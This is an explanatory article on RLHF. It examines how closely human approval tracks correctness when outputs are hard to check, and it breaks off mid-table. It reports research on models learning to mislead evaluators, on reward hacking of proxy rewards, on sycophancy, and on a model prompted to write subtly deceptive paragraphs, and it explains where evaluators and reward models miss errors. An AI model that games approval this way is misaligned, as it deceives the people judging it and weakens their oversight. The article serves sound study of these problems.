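# Human approval and correctness on tasks that are hard to check

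## Human approval as a training signal for AI

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. A language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, produces two or more answers to a request, and a person picks the one they prefer. After many thousands of these choices, the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers still use it, now alongside newer methods.

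RLHF works to the extent that people prefer answers that are actually good. Almost anyone can tell whether an answer about the capital of Peru is right, or look it up in seconds. But when the answer is a long proof, a large program or a summary of a document the judge has never read, the judge can approve a wrong answer in good faith, and training will reinforce it just as it would a right one.

Here, the *evaluator* is the person, or the model standing in for a person, who judges an output. *Approval* is the evaluator's judgement that the output is right or good, whether or not it is. *Correctness* means that the output meets the task's standard, as the best available check would show. Some tasks have hardly any standard apart from people's reactions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is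 better with asking who is president of the United States. For the poems, approval is most of what there is to know. The difference between approval and correctness matters for tasks that have an answer, and for mixed tasks such as summaries, where style is a matter of taste but the facts are not.

### How RLHF works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave training on human approval its standard form. They started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. Before training the model on human approval, they had the contractors write examples of good answers and trained it to imitate them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

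Evaluators see several outputs for the same request and say which they prefer. They often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce this to a choice of A or B before training. Chat products also collect thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary users. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. The evaluator still picks one when every answer is wrong.

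The choices are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare short summaries of Reddit posts, and gave these evaluators unusually careful instructions and feedback. Evaluators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. So a single preference is weak evidence of quality, even for texts short enough to read in a minute.

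**Fitting a reward model.** Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts evaluators' judgements and then scores new outputs in their place. It takes a request *x* and an output *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)*. For each comparison, Stiennon and colleagues used the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

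where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Say the reward model scores one summary 1.5 and another −0.5. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model puts an 88% chance on the evaluator preferring the higher-scoring summary. If the evaluator did, the loss is small (0.13). If the evaluator chose the other one, the loss is large (2.13), and training moves the two scores towards the evaluator's verdict.

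**Training against the score.** The language model now writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues maximized

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives output *y*, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the earlier, imitation-trained model gives it. The subtracted term (the KL penalty) grows when the model gives high probability to outputs that the earlier model would rarely have produced, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty partly serves to keep the model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable.

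The only outside input to either formula is which output the evaluator chose, and neither includes a term for correctness. The reward will roughly track correctness if evaluators' choices do, but nothing else in the procedure corrects the reward if they don't.

Developers have since changed the method in several ways, but this remains true. They repeat the cycle with new comparisons instead of running it once. Some skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimization. Many replace some or all of the human evaluators with AI models, which is cheaper. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the trained model may then pick up the AI evaluators' biases.

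The largest change is that developers now also train on automatic checks of correctness, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. Lambert treats this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as a separate stage and describes RLHF as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. But approval is still the training signal for much of the work that has no automatic check, and a good deal of that work has right and wrong answers. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model's score "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article (quoted in Willison 2024). Training on checkable rewards has since grown a great deal for mathematics and code, but his question about summaries is still a good one.

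### Three quantities in a 200-page contract

Suppose a company asks a model for a two-page summary of a 200-page supply contract. The summary states that the company may leave the contract on 90 days' notice. Page 12 of the contract grants that right, but a schedule on page 171 suspends it for the first three years. The summary omits the schedule, so it is wrong on a point that could cost the company a lot of money.

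An evaluator has half an hour to review the summary, which is incorrect. She reads it, looks up a few of its statements, finds the notice period on page 12 and approves. The reward model, which has learned from many such verdicts, predicts her approval and gives the summary a high score because it is clear, well organized and specific about numbers, like other summaries that evaluators preferred.

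Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give these quantities separate symbols. R\* is what the developer truly wants, here a correct summary. R^human is the rating that a person gives, usually alone and under a time limit. R^train is the automatic score that training maximizes. Each of the last two stands in for the one before it, which takes too much effort to obtain. People overlook subtle errors and rate assertive or long answers too highly. These mistakes affect R^human, and a reward model that imitates people well will reproduce them in R^train.

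The reward model's scores can also diverge from human approval. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizing models to different degrees against one reward model, then asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less and less, until its predictions were the opposite of their preferences. A developer can detect that failure by showing the outputs to evaluators. The failure in the contract example is harder to detect, because the evaluator has already reviewed the output and would probably give the same verdict if asked again under the same conditions.

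Measuring correctness requires a better check than the one that produced the approval. A *gold label* is a trusted verdict on correctness that a study uses to score evaluators and models. For the contract, two lawyers might each read all 200 pages without a deadline, compare every statement in the summary with the clauses, and then resolve their disagreements. Wen and colleagues used questions about long passages, for which three to five people without time limits had settled the right answer, and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Such labels are the best available check, but they can still be wrong, because both lawyers may overlook something on page 171 and a faulty program may pass all its tests.

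The word "gold" also has another, potentially confusing use in this literature. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experimental setting in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human feedback, so that researchers can cheaply study a smaller model that imitates it. Results from that setting show how far a reward model is from simulated approval, but not whether approval tracks correctness.

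### Hard to check and hard to do

A task is *hard to check* when a given evaluator, with the time and tools available, often cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The same task may become easy to check with a different evaluator, more time or better tools. Few tasks, if any, seem hard to check under all conditions.

The simplest case is a lack of time. At two minutes a page, reading the contract once takes nearly seven hours, but the evaluator had half an hour. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their evaluators needed over 12 hours on average to read a whole book, but only about two and a half minutes to read a short passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it.

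Wu and colleagues therefore had a model summarize short passages, then summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, evaluators compared the new summary only with the short text it was based on. This let people who had never read the book judge the summaries, but it made them dependent on the lower-level summaries, and they agreed with each other less often when they found those summaries incoherent. In the contract case, if the summary of the last fifty pages leaves out the schedule on page 171, an evaluator who works from section summaries won't know the schedule exists. Models can also help evaluators by pointing out problems. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model had written criticisms for them to consider.

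How hard a task is to check can differ from how hard it is to do. Factoring 8,051, which means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, takes some patience by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. When a number is hundreds of digits long, factoring it can be beyond any ordinary computer, while multiplying the factors to check the answer remains trivial. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as a similar case, then lists tasks that are harder to check relative to the work of doing them. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test.

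Measurements on AI models show that checking an answer can take less work than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that the model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer to a difficult web-search question, and 18 to verify one. The same paper mentions that the reverse can be true of code, since a program may be quick to write but need a full audit before anyone can call it secure. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested language models as checkers of solutions, distinguishes puzzles such as sudoku from tasks such as factual recall, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, so a person who does not know the fact and cannot look it up is no better able to judge an answer than to give one.

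A legal summary, like the essay and the audit, is hard to check. A model can write two fluent pages in under a minute, but the evaluator then has seven hours of reading to do. This is partly because an omission leaves her nothing to look up. She can find the clause that grants a right by searching the contract for "90 days", but to learn that no other clause takes that right away, she has to read the rest or rely on someone who has.

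Preparation can make a task easier to check, as Wei also notes. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark. Similarly, a lawyer would have to read the contract properly only once to list its 40 most important provisions, and an evaluator could then quickly check any number of summaries against that list.

The case for RLHF depends on checking being easier than doing. Lambert describes a core intuition behind the method, which is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments from his time at OpenAI, largely shared that view. He thought people hired to judge chatbot answers could usually tell whether an answer was good, but he expected this to stop being true as the tasks got harder. He also thought gold labels had a limit, because at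 some point there will be no better-informed person left to pay for a better verdict.

### The claim in four premises

The worry about approval as a training signal is an argument with four premises.

1. **Approval tracks correctness where people can check.** This is why the method works at all. When Ouyang and colleagues gave their models tasks whose answers should contain nothing beyond the text in the request, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Imitation of good answers deserves some of the credit for that, so it is not a clean test of approval alone.
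2. **Approval tracks correctness less well where people cannot check.** Some decline follows almost from the definition of a hard-to-check task. The open questions are how steep it is on real work, and whether the errors are random slips or lean in a direction that a model could learn.
3. **The labels people give do not force a learner to follow correctness rather than approval.** Where evaluators judge well, a rule that favours correct outputs and a rule that favours whatever evaluators would approve fit the labels equally well.
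4. **Training for approval can widen the gap.** A wrong output that wins approval earns as much reward as a right one. If convincing errors are easier to produce than correct answers, training will make them more common.

None of these premises requires that the model intend to deceive anyone, and some could be true while others are false. If AI assistance let evaluators check everything that mattered, the second premise would fail in practice and the remaining two would lose most of their importance. The third is compatible with a good outcome, because where the labels leave a question open, a model may still come to follow correctness for other reasons. The fourth concerns a change during training, so testing it requires measurements from before and after. What follows therefore tests the premises one by one, which first requires a way to measure how closely approval tracks correctness.

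## How to measure whether approval tracks correctness

Suppose a study has 1,000 model outputs, each with an evaluator's verdict and a gold label. Every output then belongs in one of four cells.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| **Rejected** | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

The contract summary that omitted page 171 is a false positive, since the evaluator approved it and it was wrong. Two rates describe how an evaluator behaves:

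$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

An evaluator's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that she approves, and her false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who approves everything has a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%, and her approval carries no information. The difference, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose approval is unrelated to correctness. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing between AI judges because it does not depend on what share of the outputs is correct.

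The other common measure is the correlation between approval and correctness. For two yes-or-no quantities this is the phi coefficient:

$$\varphi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(FN+TN)(TP+FN)(FP+TN)}}$$

Phi is 1 if the evaluator approves exactly the correct outputs, 0 if her approval is unrelated to correctness, and −1 if she approves exactly the wrong ones.

### Three worked cases

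| | Easy task | Hard task | Easy-task evaluator, few correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| TPR | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| FPR | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Approved outputs that are wrong | 10% | 46% | 68% |

On the easy task, the evaluator approves 450 of the 500 correct outputs and 50 of the 500 wrong ones. On the hard task, she approves 350 correct outputs and 300 wrong ones. Phi falls to about 0.10, and her approval predicts correctness only slightly better than a coin toss.

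In the last column the evaluator is exactly as good as on the easy task, but only 50 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. She approves 45 of them. She also approves 10% of the 950 wrong outputs, which is 95, so about two thirds of what she approves is wrong. Phi falls to about 0.50 although her skill has not changed at all. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite phi, with θ for the share of outputs that are correct and p for the share she approves:

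$$\varphi = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}}$$

The first factor describes the evaluator, and the square root depends on the mix of outputs she sees. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Mind your prevalence!* about models that predict the biological effects of chemicals. In their example, a model is worse at recognizing both classes on a second test set than on the first, but its phi goes up only because the second set has a different mix of classes.

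Harder tasks will often change both factors, since models get fewer answers right and people get worse at judging them. A study that reports only a lower correlation on harder tasks therefore hasn't shown that evaluators judge those tasks less accurately. To test the second premise, we need the two rates. To know how much to trust an approved output, we also need the share of outputs that are correct.

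An evaluator's two rates can also vary with the model being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Rates measured on one model's outputs may not hold for another model, or presumably for the same model after more training.

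**Why the approval rate is a poor substitute.** Developers often have no gold labels and look only at how many outputs people approve. That share is

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

On the hard task, the evaluator would approve 60% of the outputs if every one were wrong and 70% if every one were correct. The whole range from useless to perfect fits into ten percentage points. If we know both rates, we can work backwards from approval to correctness:

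$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). But the correction divides by J, so on the hard task a two-point error in the approval rate becomes a twenty-point error in the estimate of correctness. Fiedler found that corrected estimates become unreliable in this way when J is small. In one comparison, he applied error rates measured on one model to both models, and the corrected scores put the worse model ahead with high confidence.

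The table covers verdicts on single outputs, but RLHF mostly uses choices between outputs. An equivalent measure for choices is how often an evaluator prefers the correct output when shown one correct and one wrong. If she judges each separately and chooses at random when she would approve both or reject both, she picks the correct one with probability (1 + J)/2, which is 90% on the easy task and 55% on the hard one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used pairs like this to test reward models, and reported the results separately from a test of how well the same models predicted human preferences. The reward model with the best average picked the correct answer in 79% of pairs on mathematics problems, but only 59% on the science questions of the GPQA benchmark.

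### Random and systematic errors

An FPR of 60% can arise in different ways. Evaluators might be tired, so that each has a 60% chance of approving any given wrong output. Or they might all approve the wrong outputs that cite page numbers and reject the ones that don't. Both cases produce the same table, but in the second the errors are systematic, meaning that features of the output predict them.

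The usual remedy for unreliable verdicts is to collect more of them. Suppose three raters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If 101 raters are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, adding raters makes the majority more accurate only if each rater is right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three raters is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that further.

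The hard-task evaluator is in that position whenever the output is wrong. She is right 55% of the time across all outputs, but she approves 60% of the wrong ones. She is therefore right on only 40% of those, and three evaluators like her would catch fewer wrong outputs by majority vote than she does alone. If their errors are independent, counting approvals instead of taking the majority avoids this problem. About 70% of evaluators would approve a correct output and about 60% would approve a wrong one, so a few hundred verdicts per output would separate most of them. A reward model does something similar with fewer verdicts per output, because it pools verdicts on similar outputs.

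None of this helps when evaluators share their errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can vote in secret, without influencing each other, and still make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence or methods. Suppose evaluators are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. They are right 60% of the time on average, and a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, the same as for three independent evaluators who are each right 60% of the time. With 101 evaluators, the majority is right about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if they were independent. It gets nearly every ordinary question right but nearly every misleading one wrong, so adding evaluators can't raise its accuracy above 80%.

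A hundred evaluators with half an hour each would mostly approve the contract summary, and their agreement would look reassuring but be misleading, because they would be making the same error. Random errors mainly add noise to the training signal, which more data can average out, but a model can learn a systematic error from the labels. To find systematic errors, a study has to use gold labels to compare the FPR, the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators approve, across kinds of output, such as long and short answers or confident and hesitant ones.

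### Weak before training, or broken by it

All of these measurements apply to a particular set of outputs, and training changes which outputs a model produces. Approval may be a poor signal of correctness from the start, because evaluators misjudge the outputs the model already gives, or it may become one later, if training on their approval moves the model towards outputs they misjudge.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition that separates these. They start from a *base policy*, which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning, and from two rewards. R is the true reward, which the developer cannot observe directly, and R̃ is the *proxy*, which training maximizes. For a model that gives one answer *y* per request, R̃ counts as a correlated proxy if

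$$r = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(y) - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma} \cdot \frac{R(y) - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

where the m's and σ's are the means and standard deviations of the two rewards over the base policy's outputs. This is an ordinary correlation. If R̃ is approval and R is correctness, both yes or no, then r is simply phi, measured before training. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy:

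$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[R]$$

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, where people rarely block on-ramps, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them never got on.

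The definition does not limit how far the proxy and the true reward can differ on outputs that the base policy never gives. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) also stress this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. A phi of 0.80 before training may therefore not hold afterwards, and the only way to know is to collect new gold labels on the trained model's outputs.

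A weak starting correlation does make the later failure harder to rule out. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward must rise if the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, exceeds

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where χ² measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the base policy's. (The proof assumes that the trained model gives only outputs the base policy sometimes gives.) The gain can never be larger than √χ² itself. With r = 0.80 it has to reach 60% of that maximum, which is demanding but possible. With r = 0.10 it has to reach 99.5%, so in practice there is almost no guarantee left.

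The evidence for the definition is weaker for RLHF than for traffic. Unrestrained training pushed the true reward below the base policy's in all five of the paper's settings. But in the RLHF setting, the "true" reward was just a larger reward model, and the paper found that training could exploit that model too.

The definition is also narrower than the fourth premise. If training on the easy task still leaves half the outputs correct but makes the wrong ones more convincing, the FPR might rise from 10% to 60%. Approval would then rise from 50% to 75%, and phi would drop from 0.80 to about 0.35. This isn't reward hacking under the definition, because correctness hasn't fallen, but the gap between approval and correctness has widened, as the premise describes. A study can detect this only by measuring approval and correctness separately.

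### What gold labels cost and what they miss

In one setting that Lee and colleagues worked out, about 200 gold labels were enough to estimate a model's accuracy with an interval less than ten points wide. This was a favourable case, because the judge had a J of 0.60 and the estimated accuracy was close to zero, which the interval cannot extend below. On the hard task, 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs would give a 95% interval for J of roughly −0.03 to 0.23. Because that interval includes zero, it would not establish that approval is related to correctness at all. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,400 labels. If only 5% of outputs are correct, a study has to check about 2,000 of them to find 100 correct ones.

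Labeling answers as correct or incorrect takes little time when a program can check them, but much longer when lawyers have to review contracts. If two lawyers read each 200-page contract at two minutes a page, labeling 200 contracts takes around 2,700 hours of reading. Studies therefore tend to choose questions with known answers, which are not always the ones where people worry most that approval doesn't track correctness.

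Frick and colleagues checked answers with a program, but a program that compares final answers will pass a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning. Partly for that reason, they dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time. This made the labels more trustworthy, but it removed the questions on which correct outputs are rarest. On those questions, most of the outputs that even a good evaluator approves are wrong.

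Some studies use human judgement as the gold label. Lee and colleagues do so openly, which is reasonable if the question is how well an AI judge imitates people. But on a hard-to-check task, this measures agreement with human approval, not correctness. Expert labels are better but far from perfect. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images. He also shows by simulation that when the reference labels contain errors, a classifier no better than chance can score a fairly high phi coefficient.

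Mistakes in the gold labels make the measured phi too low if they are independent of the evaluator's mistakes, and too high if the gold labellers and the evaluator miss the same flaws. On the hard task, for example, the evaluator approves 300 wrong outputs. If the gold labellers overlook the flaws in 200 of those and mark them correct, the measured phi is about 0.43, when the true value is 0.10.

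## How often people approve wrong answers to difficult questions

An evaluator can read a short answer in full, which removes the main problem with the 200-page contract. She may still approve a wrong answer because she doesn't know the subject or can't follow the reasoning. Many difficult questions with short answers have known answers that can serve as gold labels, so researchers can use them to test the first two premises without length affecting the results.

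### Checking answers across a range of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, had people check language models' answers to five kinds of question: additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. The models dated from 2020 to 2023 and included GPT-4. The researchers recruited the participants, mostly non-experts, online and paid them £9 an hour. Participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "avoidant" (the model had not really answered), or said they were unsure. Software determined the correct labels by comparing the models' answers with known ones.

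In a separate survey, people estimated how likely the average person is to fail at such questions, and the researchers used these estimates to build a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. They hoped to find a safe range at the easy end, where models rarely made mistakes and people caught the few they did make. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams.

The anagrams are hard to solve but easy to check. One of the hardest was "elmtweoascnednkg", with a difficulty of 97. Once a model answers "acknowledgements", anyone can check it by crossing off the sixteen letters. A question about the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto had a similar difficulty, 92, but someone who doesn't know Ontario can't tell from the answer whether it is right. So the first premise holds up well here, even on some tasks that most people could not do themselves.

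How often people mistake wrong answers for right ones depends partly on how many wrong answers they see, so a rise in that number would not show that they judge hard questions less accurately. Another of the paper's findings is more informative. Models made more errors on harder questions, but people did not reject more answers. Suppose an evaluator always approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 30%, her rejections should rise from 26% to 66%. If they don't rise at all, then either her approval has little to do with correctness or her two error rates have changed with difficulty. (Some participants may also have switched to "unsure", which would weaken this inference.)

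Futurism, a technology news site, reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. That range doesn't separate approved wrong answers from rejected right ones, so it isn't a false positive rate.

Zhou and colleagues also found that older models often gave nothing recognizable as an answer, so evaluators had nothing to approve by mistake. Later models, trained on human feedback or with similar methods, gave plausible wrong answers instead. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length. Such models get many more of these questions right, but we can't infer from this how many of their wrong answers people would catch.

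### Correct answers against convincing false ones

The participants in that study judged mistakes the models happened to make. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) instead tested people on wrong answers that a model had written to persuade. They were studying sycophancy, in which a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistaken user.

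Researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a version of Anthropic's model Claude 1.3 write two kinds of paragraph about each. One refuted the misconception and explained why it was wrong. For the other, they told the model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers chose the better paragraph for each misconception, making 1,330 choices in all. The workers had minimal instructions and were not allowed to look anything up. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no particular reason to want agreement.

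The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a later model, gave of each being true. The easiest level includes "sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest includes "probability density at a given point can never exceed one". People usually preferred the truthful paragraph, but less reliably at the harder levels.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human choices, had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false paragraph in 45% of pairs and was right in the other 55%, the same rate as the hard-task evaluator in the worked example, whose J was 0.10. When the truthful answer was only a short statement such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model preferred the false paragraph for 95% of all the misconceptions. In another test, it had to pick the best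 of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer it picked failed to refute the falsehood about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge choosing from the same answers.

The trend across levels should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, one of the researchers checked the model-written misconceptions using web searches and GPT-4, but the paper says that some may still be true. Those are likely to be among the statements that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so they would tend to be at the hardest levels, where people who correctly judged them true would be marked wrong. Second, Claude 2 gave 84% of the statements less than a 5% chance of being true, so many of the levels may differ very little.

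Sharma and colleagues also looked for systematic errors in ordinary preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points. A reward model can still learn a small bias from thousands of comparisons if the bias is consistent.

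Little research has followed up on the human side of this work. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the research on sycophancy and criticized it for not evaluating how people perceive the answers.

### Questions outside the evaluator's knowledge

Even with web access, skilled people can get most difficult questions outside their field wrong. Rein and colleagues' benchmark GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, although they had unrestricted web access and took over 30 minutes on average. Guessing would give 25%. Specialists who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%.

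These people answered questions rather than judging a model's answers, but we can estimate what their scores would mean for judging. Suppose an evaluator works out her own answer and approves the model's only if it matches. A non-specialist would then approve 34% of right answers. She would approve a wrong answer only if she made the same mistake, which would happen 22% of the time if her mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, giving her a J of 0.12. A specialist using the same method would have a J of about 0.53. But if half of the non-specialist's mistakes fell on the same tempting option that the model chose, she would approve 33% of wrong answers, and her approval would carry almost no information about whether the model is right.

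A model's explanation might help a non-specialist do better, or it might talk her out of a correct answer. These questions are an extreme case, because their writers wanted them to be too hard for non-specialists. The answer key may also contain mistakes, since specialists disagreed with it on about a third of the questions. The specialists' score rises to 74% if we leave out questions they later identified as flawed.

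In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had asked on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer. The researchers then showed 96 people ten answers each, drawn from 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers written by doctors. The participants didn't know who had written them.

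People judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, but also 87% of the low-accuracy ones, which gives a J of only 0.08. They judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, and said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice. All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length doesn't explain these results. However, people found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'.

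The 87% probably overestimates the false positive rate, because "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. For example, an answer fell into that group if one physician called it accurate and three said "maybe". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which appears to have made them stricter. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate answers without knowing the source, and these physicians found the AI answers about as accurate as the doctors'. Some answers in the low-accuracy group might therefore have passed a blind review. The version of the study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 is titled *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

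### Difficulty, confidence and shared errors

These studies found different relationships between difficulty and error. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, but Zhou and colleagues found that on some kinds of question, people approved wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

AI evaluators can make the opposite mistake from the people judging medical advice and reject correct answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) divided problems into four groups by difficulty and had language models judge solutions to them. On harder problems the models approved fewer of the correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. The models often worked out their own answer and compared it with the solution, so when their answer was wrong, they rejected a correct solution. This mistake appeared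 in 39% of the wrongful rejections on the hard problems.

An evaluator who approves nearly everything can have the same low J as one who rejects nearly everything, but in training the first reinforces bad examples while the second throws away good ones.

If evaluators knew when a question was too hard for them to judge, developers could give those verdicts less weight. The evidence that they know this is limited and not encouraging. Zhou and colleagues found that people could recognize difficult questions, but didn't use this knowledge enough when judging the answers. Shekar and colleagues measured confidence directly, though for a different judgement, whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. People were right about half the time but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

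As the jury calculations showed, adding evaluators can cancel out independent mistakes but not shared ones. If people in the medical study approved 87% of low-accuracy answers overall, and each answer had about the same number of judges, then roughly three quarters or more of these answers must have been approved by most of their judges. (Even if every judge approved those answers, the rest would need approval from about half of their judges for the average to reach 87%.) A majority vote would therefore have approved most of the low-accuracy answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences to improve reward models, but this can only remove errors that people don't share.

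Different AI models can also make the same errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from separate families gave identical wrong answers to some of the hardest questions. The study didn't test models as judges, but an evaluator that would make the same mistake as the model it judges is unlikely to notice it. Using several models as judges therefore doesn't guarantee independent verdicts.

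### Would better evaluators solve the problem?

Most of these evaluators were amateurs with little time, and some had no way to look things up. A developer training a model for medicine or mathematics could instead hire people who know the subject. The GPQA scores suggest that this would help a great deal, since specialists got nearly twice as many questions right as skilled outsiders with web access. But experts also have trouble with questions that nobody has yet done the work to settle.

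*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. In an earlier experiment, experts in language processing had rated research proposals by other experts and by the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had given the AI's ideas higher scores. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, chosen at random within a topic they preferred. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the AI, spending about 52 minutes on each review. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

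| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
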